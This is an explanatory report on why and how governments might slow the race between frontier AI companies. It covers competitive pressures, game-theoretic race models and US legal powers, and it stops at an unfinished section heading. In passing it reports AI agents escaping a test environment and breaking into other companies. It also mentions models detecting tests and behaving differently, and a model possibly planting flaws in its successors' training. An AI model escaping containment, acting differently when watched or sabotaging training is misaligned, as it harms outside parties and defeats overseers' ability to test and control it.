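# Government intervention in the race between AI companies: national rules, their enforcement and their limits

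## Why might a government step into a race between AI companies?

A handful of companies, most of them American, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most generally capable of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. At the end of 2026, the leading frontier developers are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, the AI arm of Google's parent company, Alphabet; and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Meta, Microsoft and several Chinese companies also train large models. The Chinese companies include Moonshot and DeepSeek, which are known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone with enough hardware can run them.

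Each AI company gains by being first, so each has a reason to spend less time on safety. A national government can intervene in this race in many ways, from asking a company questions to taking it over. Americans argued throughout 2026 over whether their government should. The heads of the largest developers asked for binding rules, which President Donald Trump and some of his advisers opposed.

### What the companies compete for

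Customers switch quickly to whichever model is best. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI nor Google has kept the lead for long. A developer that skips one round of releases can expect to lose sales within months. Anthropic told investors as much in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public, calling frequent, overlapping releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development" (quoted in Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

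The companies also compete for capital. Training and running models takes compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres, and developers book much of it years ahead. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported that by the end of September 2026 Anthropic had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, while its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion. Only fast growth can pay such bills, and investors supply the money in the meantime. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, the largest such sale ever according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Google had announced in June that it would raise $80 billion for its own expansion. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX that month, but warned that the lead might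 not last.

Skilled researchers are scarce, and they choose among the same few employers. Being first is also valuable in itself. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, describes the prize as superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, which would give the winner's country an advantage that rival countries could not match. More immediately, models now help to build their successors, so a company with a lead may be able to extend it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) infers from the prospectus that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research in this way.

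### From training run to release

A frontier model goes through several stages, and a government could intervene at any of them. The first stage, pretraining, costs the most. The developer runs a huge amount of text and other data through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model has broad abilities. One run can last weeks or months, cost many millions of dollars and still fail. Pretraining is hard to hide because it uses so many chips at once, and a government could require developers to report a run or get permission for it. The developer then trains the model further, for instance by rewarding it when it completes tasks.

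Testing comes after training and partly overlaps with it. The developer's staff, sometimes with outside evaluators, check whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and whether it stays within its instructions. Such testing is called pre-release review when a government body does it before the public gets the model. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem that a government order cannot fix. Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that this limits its ability to judge safety.

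A company may use a model in its own business long before releasing it, and sometimes without ever releasing it. This internal deployment is now central to how developers operate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026. The company's models also do a growing part of its research, including safety research, and Anthropic warned investors that a misbehaving model could plant flaws in the training of later ones, as Nolan (2026) recounted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A law that applies only at release would not cover internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has therefore proposed that companies assess risks before each training run and before internal use, and that they wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model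 to develop the next.

How much of a model's release a regulator can undo depends on how the model was released. A developer can restrict or withdraw a model that customers reach through its own service, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

### Why a company does not slow down alone

Suppose one developer decides that its next model needs three more months of testing. It immediately loses customers, and perhaps investors and staff. Its rivals carry on, and a company that tested less may soon have the most capable model in the world. Every other developer faces the same choice, so all of them may go faster than any would like, even if each would accept a delay that also bound the others. This is a collective action problem, of which the prisoner's dilemma is the best-known form. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI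 and Meta described their industry this way when they asked the US government to help build the means for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Anthropic's record shows the pressure that competition creates. In 2023 the company promised to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* cites the remark alongside the company's rising valuation. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, described the same pressure on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most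 capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other developers kept to comparable standards.

A government might also step in because the harm from an AI failure falls largely on outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Neither had any say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover the loss from a much larger accident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Even a developer with no competitors would have too little reason to be careful, since it would not count most of the losses that fall on others.

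Companies also have their own reasons to be careful. *Radical Optionality* acknowledges that developers have a strong motive to avoid a catastrophic failure, because it would ruin their reputation and invite a harsh response from government. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that companies competing for staff take an interest in a safety practice when recruits tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. He calls this a "Race to the Top" but admits that the race to the bottom is also real. Developers sometimes hold back on their own, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January. But a delay of weeks is a small sacrifice compared with the one the petitioning employees had in mind, and Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace.

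### The means of intervention, from mildest to strongest

In the United States, Congress makes federal law, the president and the agencies carry it out, and the courts settle disputes and award damages. The states have their own legislatures and courts. Which of these bodies can act depends on how forceful the measure is.

| Intervention | What it means for a developer | Who can use it in the United States |
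|---|---|---|
| Information request | It reports what it is training, how it tests and what went wrong | Agencies can always ask; a federal or state law can make the answer compulsory |
| Standard | It has a common measure of safe practice to meet | Agencies can publish voluntary standards; binding ones need a law behind them |
| Audit | Outsiders check its claims | Congress or a state legislature can require audits; the executive can arrange them by agreement |
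| Liability | It pays for harm it causes | Courts, mostly under state law; legislatures can widen or narrow it |
| Licensing | It may not train or release until a regulator permits it | Congress must create the scheme; an agency then runs it |
| Stop order | It must halt training, use or release | An agency to which a law gives that power, or a court |
| Public ownership | The state takes over the company or part of it | Congress must authorise a takeover and pay the owners |

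The US states of California, New York and Illinois have already adopted the mildest of these measures, laws that make developers disclose safety procedures or report serious incidents. These laws stay in force unless Congress overrides them with a national law, which lawyers call preemption.

Audits do more, provided that a bad result has consequences. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Thezvi supports independent audits but doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company could not game. Liability leaves technical decisions to the company and makes it pay for bad ones. But it deters only up to the amount the company can pay, and the worst accidents would cost more than that. Amodei wants liability to continue alongside regulation, partly because he does not think liability alone is enough to ensure safety.

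Licensing and stop orders can both keep a model off the market. Under licensing, a company must satisfy the regulator before it acts, so official delays hold the company back. A stop order requires the government to find the danger and act first, which leaves the public exposed if the government is slow. Public ownership is the least likely option, though Anthropic's prospectus lists nationalisation among the political risks.

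### The case against intervening

Opponents fear delay most. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, said in August 2026 that a proposed testing body would be a "DMV for AI", after the American motor-vehicle offices notorious for their queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him predicting that models would wait in line while China won. His comparison with drug approval has some force, since Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that a new drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulators. A review a tenth as long would outlast the months in which a frontier model earns most of its money. Delay would also hurt far more than the developers, since Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI.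 The objection is much weaker against a review with a fixed deadline, such as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for internal use.

Officials also know less than the companies do. Amodei favours regulation but concedes, crediting the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and that their rules then burden companies without protecting anyone. He thinks laws written in 2023 or 2024 might well have missed the real dangers. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a continuing "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities advance rapidly while evidence about their risks comes slowly (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2026). A government can compel companies to share what they know, but the trouble with testing suggests that there is much they don't know.

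Some critics suspect that large companies want rules because rules hurt small ones. When Amodei published his proposals for legislation on 30 November, Sacks called them "regulatory capture" and argued that big laboratories can absorb fixed costs that would crush makers of small custom models, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Vice President JD Vance had already said that companies begging for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Experts told the Associated Press for *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) that companies were courting public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight shortly before they hoped to sell shares. Applying rules only above a threshold can partly meet this objection. Amodei's June proposal covers only models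 trained with more than a set amount of compute, and OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* likewise asks Congress not to burden startups or lock today's industry structure into law. But a higher threshold exempts more of the small downloadable models that worry some safety advocates.

A national rule binds a country's own companies but not foreign ones. Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risk to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by only about four months, so a long American pause could erase that lead. Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

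A government can also use its power over AI companies to punish one for political reasons. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow some military and surveillance uses, and the Department of War declared the company a supply-chain risk. A district court found in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic. A divided appeals panel upheld the supply-chain designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. An administration that could block any model would have far more power over a company in such a dispute. Amodei's proposal would limit the blocking power to four named risks and add safeguards against favouritism.

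### The case for intervening

A binding rule keeps a cautious company from falling behind its domestic competitors, because the rule delays them all. Altman and Brockman ask for shared standards for this reason, and Amodei argues that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." A rule can also protect people who have no contract with a developer and no influence over it. Customers may punish a company for a bad product, but they cannot see how it uses an unreleased model internally.

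Someone can accept this argument and still distrust the companies that make it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company was winning that race at the time. Karpf concludes that the industry should not police itself. On this view, the danger of companies capturing their regulators is a reason to keep them from drafting the rules, but not a reason to have no rules.

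Waiting for better evidence also carries risks. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He thought disclosure laws were enough while the dangers were vague, but changed his mind after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, announced in April 2026, proved able to find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and frontier models change within months, so legislators who wait for certainty may end up regulating models that are no longer in use.

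Events have also weakened the position that government can stay out. Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on his first day back in office, but in June 2026 he signed his own, setting up voluntary government testing of new models for dangerous cyber abilities. Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* argues that any government would have done something similar, because a model that threatens national security forces a response whatever the president's views on regulation. One country and one summer are limited evidence for such a strong claim, but other actions of the same administration fit it. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. In *Regulating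 AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) count such improvised measures as a debt that grows with each new patch, and want Congress to create an expert agency with its own rules to enforce.

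## When do rules make a race safer, and when do they not?

Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of technology races to work out when companies cut corners and what would stop them. The models leave out most of what real companies do, but a reader can trace each conclusion to an assumption and check that assumption against the industry.

### A game with two companies

Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to be careful or to rush. The table gives their profits in billions of dollars, with A's first.

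| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A rushes | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B is careful, A earns 8 by rushing and 6 by being careful. If B rushes, A earns 3 by rushing and 1 by being careful. A therefore earns 2 more by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both rush and earn 3 each, although they would earn 6 each if both were careful.

Suppose the government fines any company it catches rushing. With a 25% chance of detection, a fine of 10 costs a rushing company 2.5 on average. Against a careful rival, rushing is then worth 5.5 and being careful is worth 6. Against a rushing rival, the values are 0.5 and 1, so being careful is better in both cases. With a 10% chance of detection, the same fine costs only 1 on average, and both companies still rush. A fine deters rushing only if the fine times the chance of detection exceeds the gain from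 rushing, which here is 2.

That gain depends on the prize. If a company that rushed past a careful rival earned 80 instead of 8, it would gain 74 by cheating, and with a 25% chance of detection, the fine would have to be almost 300 to deter it. Fines, like liability, deter only up to what the company can pay, so if the prize is large enough, they cannot deter some violations. The government would then need a higher chance of detection or the power to stop the activity itself.

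Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) raises several risks, may bring smaller rewards than racers think, and makes opponents more likely to race. Suppose they are right, and rushing past a careful rival is worth 5 instead of 8 because haste may wreck the company that rushes. Each company then prefers to be careful if the other is careful, and to rush if the other rushes. A government may then not need heavy fines, but it has to convince each company that the other will be careful.

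### Knowing how far a rival has got

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats care as a matter of degree. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety effort, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety effort, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

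The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. When teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, a team that cuts its safety effort by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*, because the added danger affects its choice only if it wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and loss balance when safety is *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams (*n*) or their hostility (*e*) increases, and rises as skill matters more relative to corner-cutting (μ).

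Better information usually makes disaster more likely. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give no chance of disaster when neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when all capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take more risk. A leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead, and with public information its safety effort equals its lead divided by the enmity. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill counts for little. With μ and *e* both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with public knowledge and 78% with private knowledge, though complete ignorance is still safest at 50%.

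Today's developers publish test scores and release models every few weeks, so they know a good deal about one another's public models. On these assumptions, a law that only revealed who was ahead could make the race more dangerous. But the teams in this theoretical model choose their safety effort once, while real companies can respond to what others do, so information affects them differently.

### When cutting corners spreads

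*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates 100 developers who imitate each other rather than calculate their best strategy. They meet in pairs and race over a number of rounds. Each round brings some income, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize. A safe developer pays a cost and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed, *s*, but risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Some developers are always safe, some never are, and others start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Developers tend to adopt the strategy of whoever earns more, so the more profitable strategies spread.

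In a short race, where the prize is much larger than the income earned along the way, the outcome depends on two thresholds for *p*, the probability that an unsafe developer suffers a setback and loses everything. If cutting corners makes a developer *s* times as fast, two unsafe developers each earn, on average, *s*(1 − *p*) times as much per round as two safe ones. Safety is therefore better for both when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize if it avoids a setback, and this extra temptation means that safety spreads only when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). When *s* is 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%.

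| Chance of a setback | What pays developers best as a group | What spreads | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Cutting corners | Cutting corners | Suppresses useful innovation |
| 33% to 78% | Safety | Cutting corners | Leaves developers better off |
| Above 78% | Safety | Safety | Little, since they are already safe |

Developers need a rule under a wider range of conditions when there are more competitors. With many teams, at least one is likely to cut corners and win, so safety no longer spreads without a rule under any conditions.

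The simulation also includes a mild penalty, in which an unsafe developer has some chance of being found out and losing that round's income. In a short race this changes neither threshold, even if the developer also loses its income in every later round, because it can still win the prize. As in the two-company game, the penalty has to be large compared with what a developer can win by cheating. In a long race most of the money comes from the rounds themselves, so monitoring matters much more. Monitoring can even be too strict where the danger is low, because safe developers may then take over although everyone would earn more by taking risks.

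Both halves of this result are relevant to AI companies. Developers earn billions of dollars a quarter from current models, as in the long race, but they also hope to gain a lasting lead by automating research, as in the short one. Losing sales might deter a company that cares mostly about revenue but have little effect on one that thinks it is close to a lasting lead.

The warning about lost innovation depends on how Han and colleagues measure welfare. They average the developers' payoffs, so a 30% chance of a setback is acceptable if the gains are large enough. The results for a short race still hold when the setback also hits other racers. But the average excludes people outside the race, and companies like those that OpenAI's escaped agents broke into would have good reason to ask for a lower threshold.

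An experiment with human players gives these models some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe choices immediately brought faster progress and more money, but added to a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The participants' early moves, their opponents' behaviour and their fear of falling behind all led to unsafe choices, so appetite for risk alone does not explain them. A game for small stakes is weak evidence of how a board of directors would act, but the finding fits the companies' own account that they hurry because they expect their rivals to.

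### Whether a shared danger restrains the companies

In Tan's (2025) model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the risk of a disaster that would ruin every company does not delay the release of a powerful AI, however large the loss. Two players each choose when to release, and waiting gives safety research more time. A player moves first once leading is worth at least as much as following. The expected loss from a disaster is the same for leader and follower, so it cancels out of the comparison, as *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) explains. Tan uses the term "Suicide Region" for the range in which players race even though their expected payoff is negative. A fine or a damages award would not cancel out, because only the company that released the system would pay it.

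*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that a shared danger can restrain companies, because a company in the model can lower the danger by holding back. Two companies choose their speed at every moment, from 0 to a maximum of 1, while safety knowledge advances at a steady speed, *g*. There is no danger as long as the leading company is level with safety knowledge or behind it. If it moves ahead, a disaster that ends both companies' profits becomes possible. Each company's profits rise at a rate α with its own progress and fall at a rate β with its rival's.

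The outcome depends on the danger of racing, which the two economists express as a single rate. If the rate is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing ahead. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, constant racing by both is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down at least for a while. Between the two values, either racing or pacing can last. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, this middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. At a danger of 0.9, both companies would be better off pacing, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 if it races at once. This small difference is enough to keep the race going. A government could get such companies to show restraint with fairly little intervention if it gave each one good reason to expect restraint from the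 other.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a company can develop a model internally for a period *L* before its rival sees it, it can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the rival responds. In the middle range, with a cap on how high the danger can climb, pacing survives only if *L* is short enough. Internal deployment creates such a delay today, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within a company could shorten it. Their result is compatible with the one in *Racing to the Precipice*, because knowledge of a rival's progress is dangerous when it only gives a company a reason to hurry, but useful when the company can use it to match its rival's restraint.

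A government that only partly improves monitoring could undo an informal truce between companies that distrust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a company that stops developing cannot start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, both companies may race until disaster comes. *Racing to Ruin* then adds the possibility that a rival is a type that never stops. In one worked example, each company believes there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is reasonable and not of this type. Both can still agree to stop together when news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average, because waiting for proof is then too risky. If news arrives somewhat faster, each prefers to carry on until it sees the other stop, so neither does. Stopping becomes possible again only when the delay drops below about 0.6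 periods, because a company that stops first can then count on a quick response from a reasonable rival. A government could avoid this problem by ordering both companies to stop on the same date.

In these models, companies know how dangerous their work is and count only their own lost profits. In reality, companies disagree about the danger, so they would also disagree about which range they are in. A level of danger that doesn't restrain them may also be far too high for everyone else.

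### One careful company or a rule for all

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the difference between restraint by one company and restraint by all. In the model, three developers go through a period in which AI advances from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. When they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common limit on research, set to maximise their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the chance is 6%. If the limit can extend the period by at most 12 months, the chance is 47%.

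In the model, a developer accepts a month of delay only if it reduces the danger by enough, measured in units of one hundredth of cumulative hazard (the running total of each month's danger). Under a common rule, the month must remove 0.25 units to make up for receiving profits later. A racing developer requires about 8.3 units: the same 0.25, another 0.5 because it counts only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 because delay improves its rivals' chances of winning the commercial prize. A common rule eliminates the last two parts, since the odds don't change when every developer delays.

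A company that slows down alone achieves much less. Its rivals slow down by less than it does, and in the basic version of the model they do not respond at all to a small change. In the model, a step like Anthropic's six-week delay would have little effect on rivals. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties or limit on speed. In the model, it can make development safer but not slower, because each developer still gains as much by going faster.

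The percentages deserve little weight. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The commercial contest explains about 65% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, but its large role is partly a result of Gan setting its strength so that racing developers spend half their compute on research. The joint optimum leaves 0.06% of compute for capability research, close to a standstill, because the model ignores what customers would gain from better AI. The advantage of a common rule over restraint by one company is a more reliable result, since it follows from the contest for the prize and the danger each company creates for others.

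The number of companies also matters. In Gan's calculations, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing developers and 81% with four or five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) takes a different approach and finds that when a fixed stock of resources is divided among more companies, the industry puts more of it into speed and less into safety. Beyond a critical number, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Mergers, limits on resources or a cautious public competitor could help in some circumstances. But mergers would also leave fewer people in control of the technology, a drawback that the calculation of risk doesn't include.

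In Gan's model, if every developer published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But real open releases come late and leave much research private, and foreign rivals can use them too.

Competition can encourage companies to invest in preventing some kinds of harm, including toxic output, misuse and misinformation. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several others, which build competing products on it. In this model, competition generally leads the product makers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of the safety it provides. Frontier developers are in the supplier's position when they sell access to their models, so competition could make chatbots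 and office software reasonably safe but still leave the underlying model less safe than it should be.

### When safer technology encourages more risk

A government could fund safety research instead of limiting the companies' speed, but Robert Trager and colleagues have questioned how much this would achieve. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a hypothetical breakthrough that makes many AI systems, but not all, safe with little loss of performance. A company that learns of it can keep its old pace and face less risk, or it can use the safety gain to go faster. If a discovery halves the danger of each step and companies then take twice as many steps, the total danger is unchanged. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which cites a 2022 working paper by Trager's group, concludes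 that technical safety research alone may not be enough.

A faster race need not cancel all the benefit of a safety improvement. In one of Gan's calculations, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same pace. Racing developers respond by raising the share of compute they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the cases with more productive safety research, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit. Requiring every developer to devote 25% of its compute to safety, up from 5%, would lower the chance to about 54%, even though developers would put all the rest into capability research.

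In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety also makes pacing easier to sustain, because companies that keep level with safety knowledge give up less growth when that knowledge advances quickly. But this assumes that there is a level of capability below which no danger exists, and that both companies know what it is. Regulators have no measure of that level for frontier models today. Even in the model, racing can remain an equilibrium if safety knowledge advances just slightly more slowly than the companies can.

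## What can the US government order under existing law?

No US law gives an official a general power to stop a company from training a frontier model. An administration that wants to slow a developer has to use laws that Congress passed for other reasons, mostly to speed up military production or to control dealings with foreigners. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 legal memorandum, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, examined whether these laws could support a licensing system for AI. It concluded that they could not, though several could support parts of one. Courts, Congress and two presidents have since changed the legal situation.

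All of these powers are hardest to apply to a purely domestic training run. For example, if a company trains a model in Texas with American staff and investors and has no customers yet, nothing crosses a border and nothing is on sale.

| Power | What the government can do | What it needs first | Could it stop a domestic training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Put its own orders first; allocate materials, services and facilities | A judgement that national defence requires it | Perhaps, on an untested reading |
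| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Demand information | A need for the information to administer the Act | No |
| Export controls | Require a licence for exports and for access by foreign nationals | A national security or foreign policy reason | Only indirectly, through foreign staff |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Regulate or prohibit dealings with foreigners | A declared emergency with a foreign source | No |
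| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Close or take over radio stations and some devices | A proclamation of war or national emergency | Perhaps, on a reading that no court has accepted |
| Procurement | Attach conditions to federal contracts | A company that wants the contract | Only if the company agrees |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Act against unfair or deceptive practices | Likely harm to consumers | Possibly, one case at a time |

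### Orders to industry

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War. Title I gives the president two powers to direct companies. Under the priorities power, the president can make a company accept a government order and fill it before its other orders. The regulations rate these orders DO or DX. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of unrated orders. Under the allocations power, the president can distribute materials, services and facilities in whatever way seems necessary or appropriate for national defence.

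Congress has repeatedly widened the definition of "national defense", and official guidance applies both powers to terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters, all of which appear in the literature on AI risk. But the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists two findings that the president must also make before the government can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The material must be scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and the government must be unable to meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market. Advanced chips might well qualify, but a model that nobody has trained yet is not scarce in this sense.

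Recent presidents have used the DPA to increase the supply of particular goods. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used priority orders to obtain masks and ventilators sooner. In 2026 Trump used other parts of the Act to raise munitions output, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. He also used them to make funding available for oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. No administration has used the allocations power since the end of the Cold War.

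The Institute for Law & AI memorandum describes two ways the government could use Title I to restrict a training run. It could allocate scarce chips only to developers that meet its safety requirements, or it could order a developer that fails to meet them to put other work first. Suppose a company plans to spend the spring training a model on 80% of its chips. If the government placed a DX order for computing that needed the same chips, the company would have to fill that order before it could use them for the training run. The company would probably sue, and the government would have to persuade a judge that it needed the computing and had not placed the order just to occupy the chips.

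Critics of using the DPA on AI say that the Act is about production, not restriction. The memorandum finds this argument weak, and history gives that view some support. During the Korean War the government rationed steel, copper and aluminium, which left civilian manufacturers with less, though it did so to supply weapons factories. Cutting off a company's chips because its product is dangerous would be a new use of the Act, and the memorandum calls it unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?* (Rinehart, 2024) goes further and finds no clear provision in the Act that would let a president stop work on a domestic AI system. The two readings are closer than they appear, because the allocations power is worded broadly enough to cover such an order but does not mention one. A court's ruling would depend largely on whether the judges required explicit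 wording.

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to obtain Claude from Anthropic on the Pentagon's terms. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the end of the week. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that the legality of such an order depends on what the government demands. In passages reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act*, he distinguishes a demand for the same model without Anthropic's contractual limits on its use from a demand that Anthropic retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Commerce Department regulations let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. Anthropic could rely on that rule more confidently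 against an order for a retrained model than against an order for the existing model on new terms.

A person who wilfully disobeys a Title I order risks a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine would be negligible for a company with billions of dollars in quarterly revenue, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

### Reports to the government

Section 705 of the DPA lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. President Joe Biden used this power in October 2023 in Executive Order 14110, the first federal attempt to supervise frontier models. The order told the Commerce Department to collect ongoing reports from companies developing or planning to develop powerful general-purpose models. The companies had to describe their training runs and how they protected those runs, who held the model's parameters,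 and what happened when testers tried to make the model do harm. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that no model then on the market had reached.

The department said it had begun collecting reports by late January 2024. That September it proposed a rule that would have required them every quarter, but it never finalized it. Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. No court had ruled on the order by then.

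Opponents argued that AI presented no national emergency and that the DPA did not cover it. The Institute for Law & AI memorandum calls these arguments doubtful but concedes that Biden's use of section 705 was unusual. The Commerce Department normally uses the section for one-off surveys of an industry. Newsroom America reported a typical one in November 2026, when the department and the Pentagon set out to survey about 500 manufacturers on what was holding back industrial 3D printing. The department had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. Permanent reporting by a few named companies looks more like regulation than a survey. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected even to peacetime surveys as an intrusion on business owners.

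A future president could require the reports again by signing an order, as long as section 705 is in force. The reports could not stop a training run, but the government could learn from them that one was under way. In a race, this kind of reporting has an advantage over public disclosure. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that could see each other's capabilities often took more risks. Section 705 generally requires officials to keep information confidential if the company asks, so the government can learn who is ahead without telling the company's rivals.

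### A law that keeps expiring

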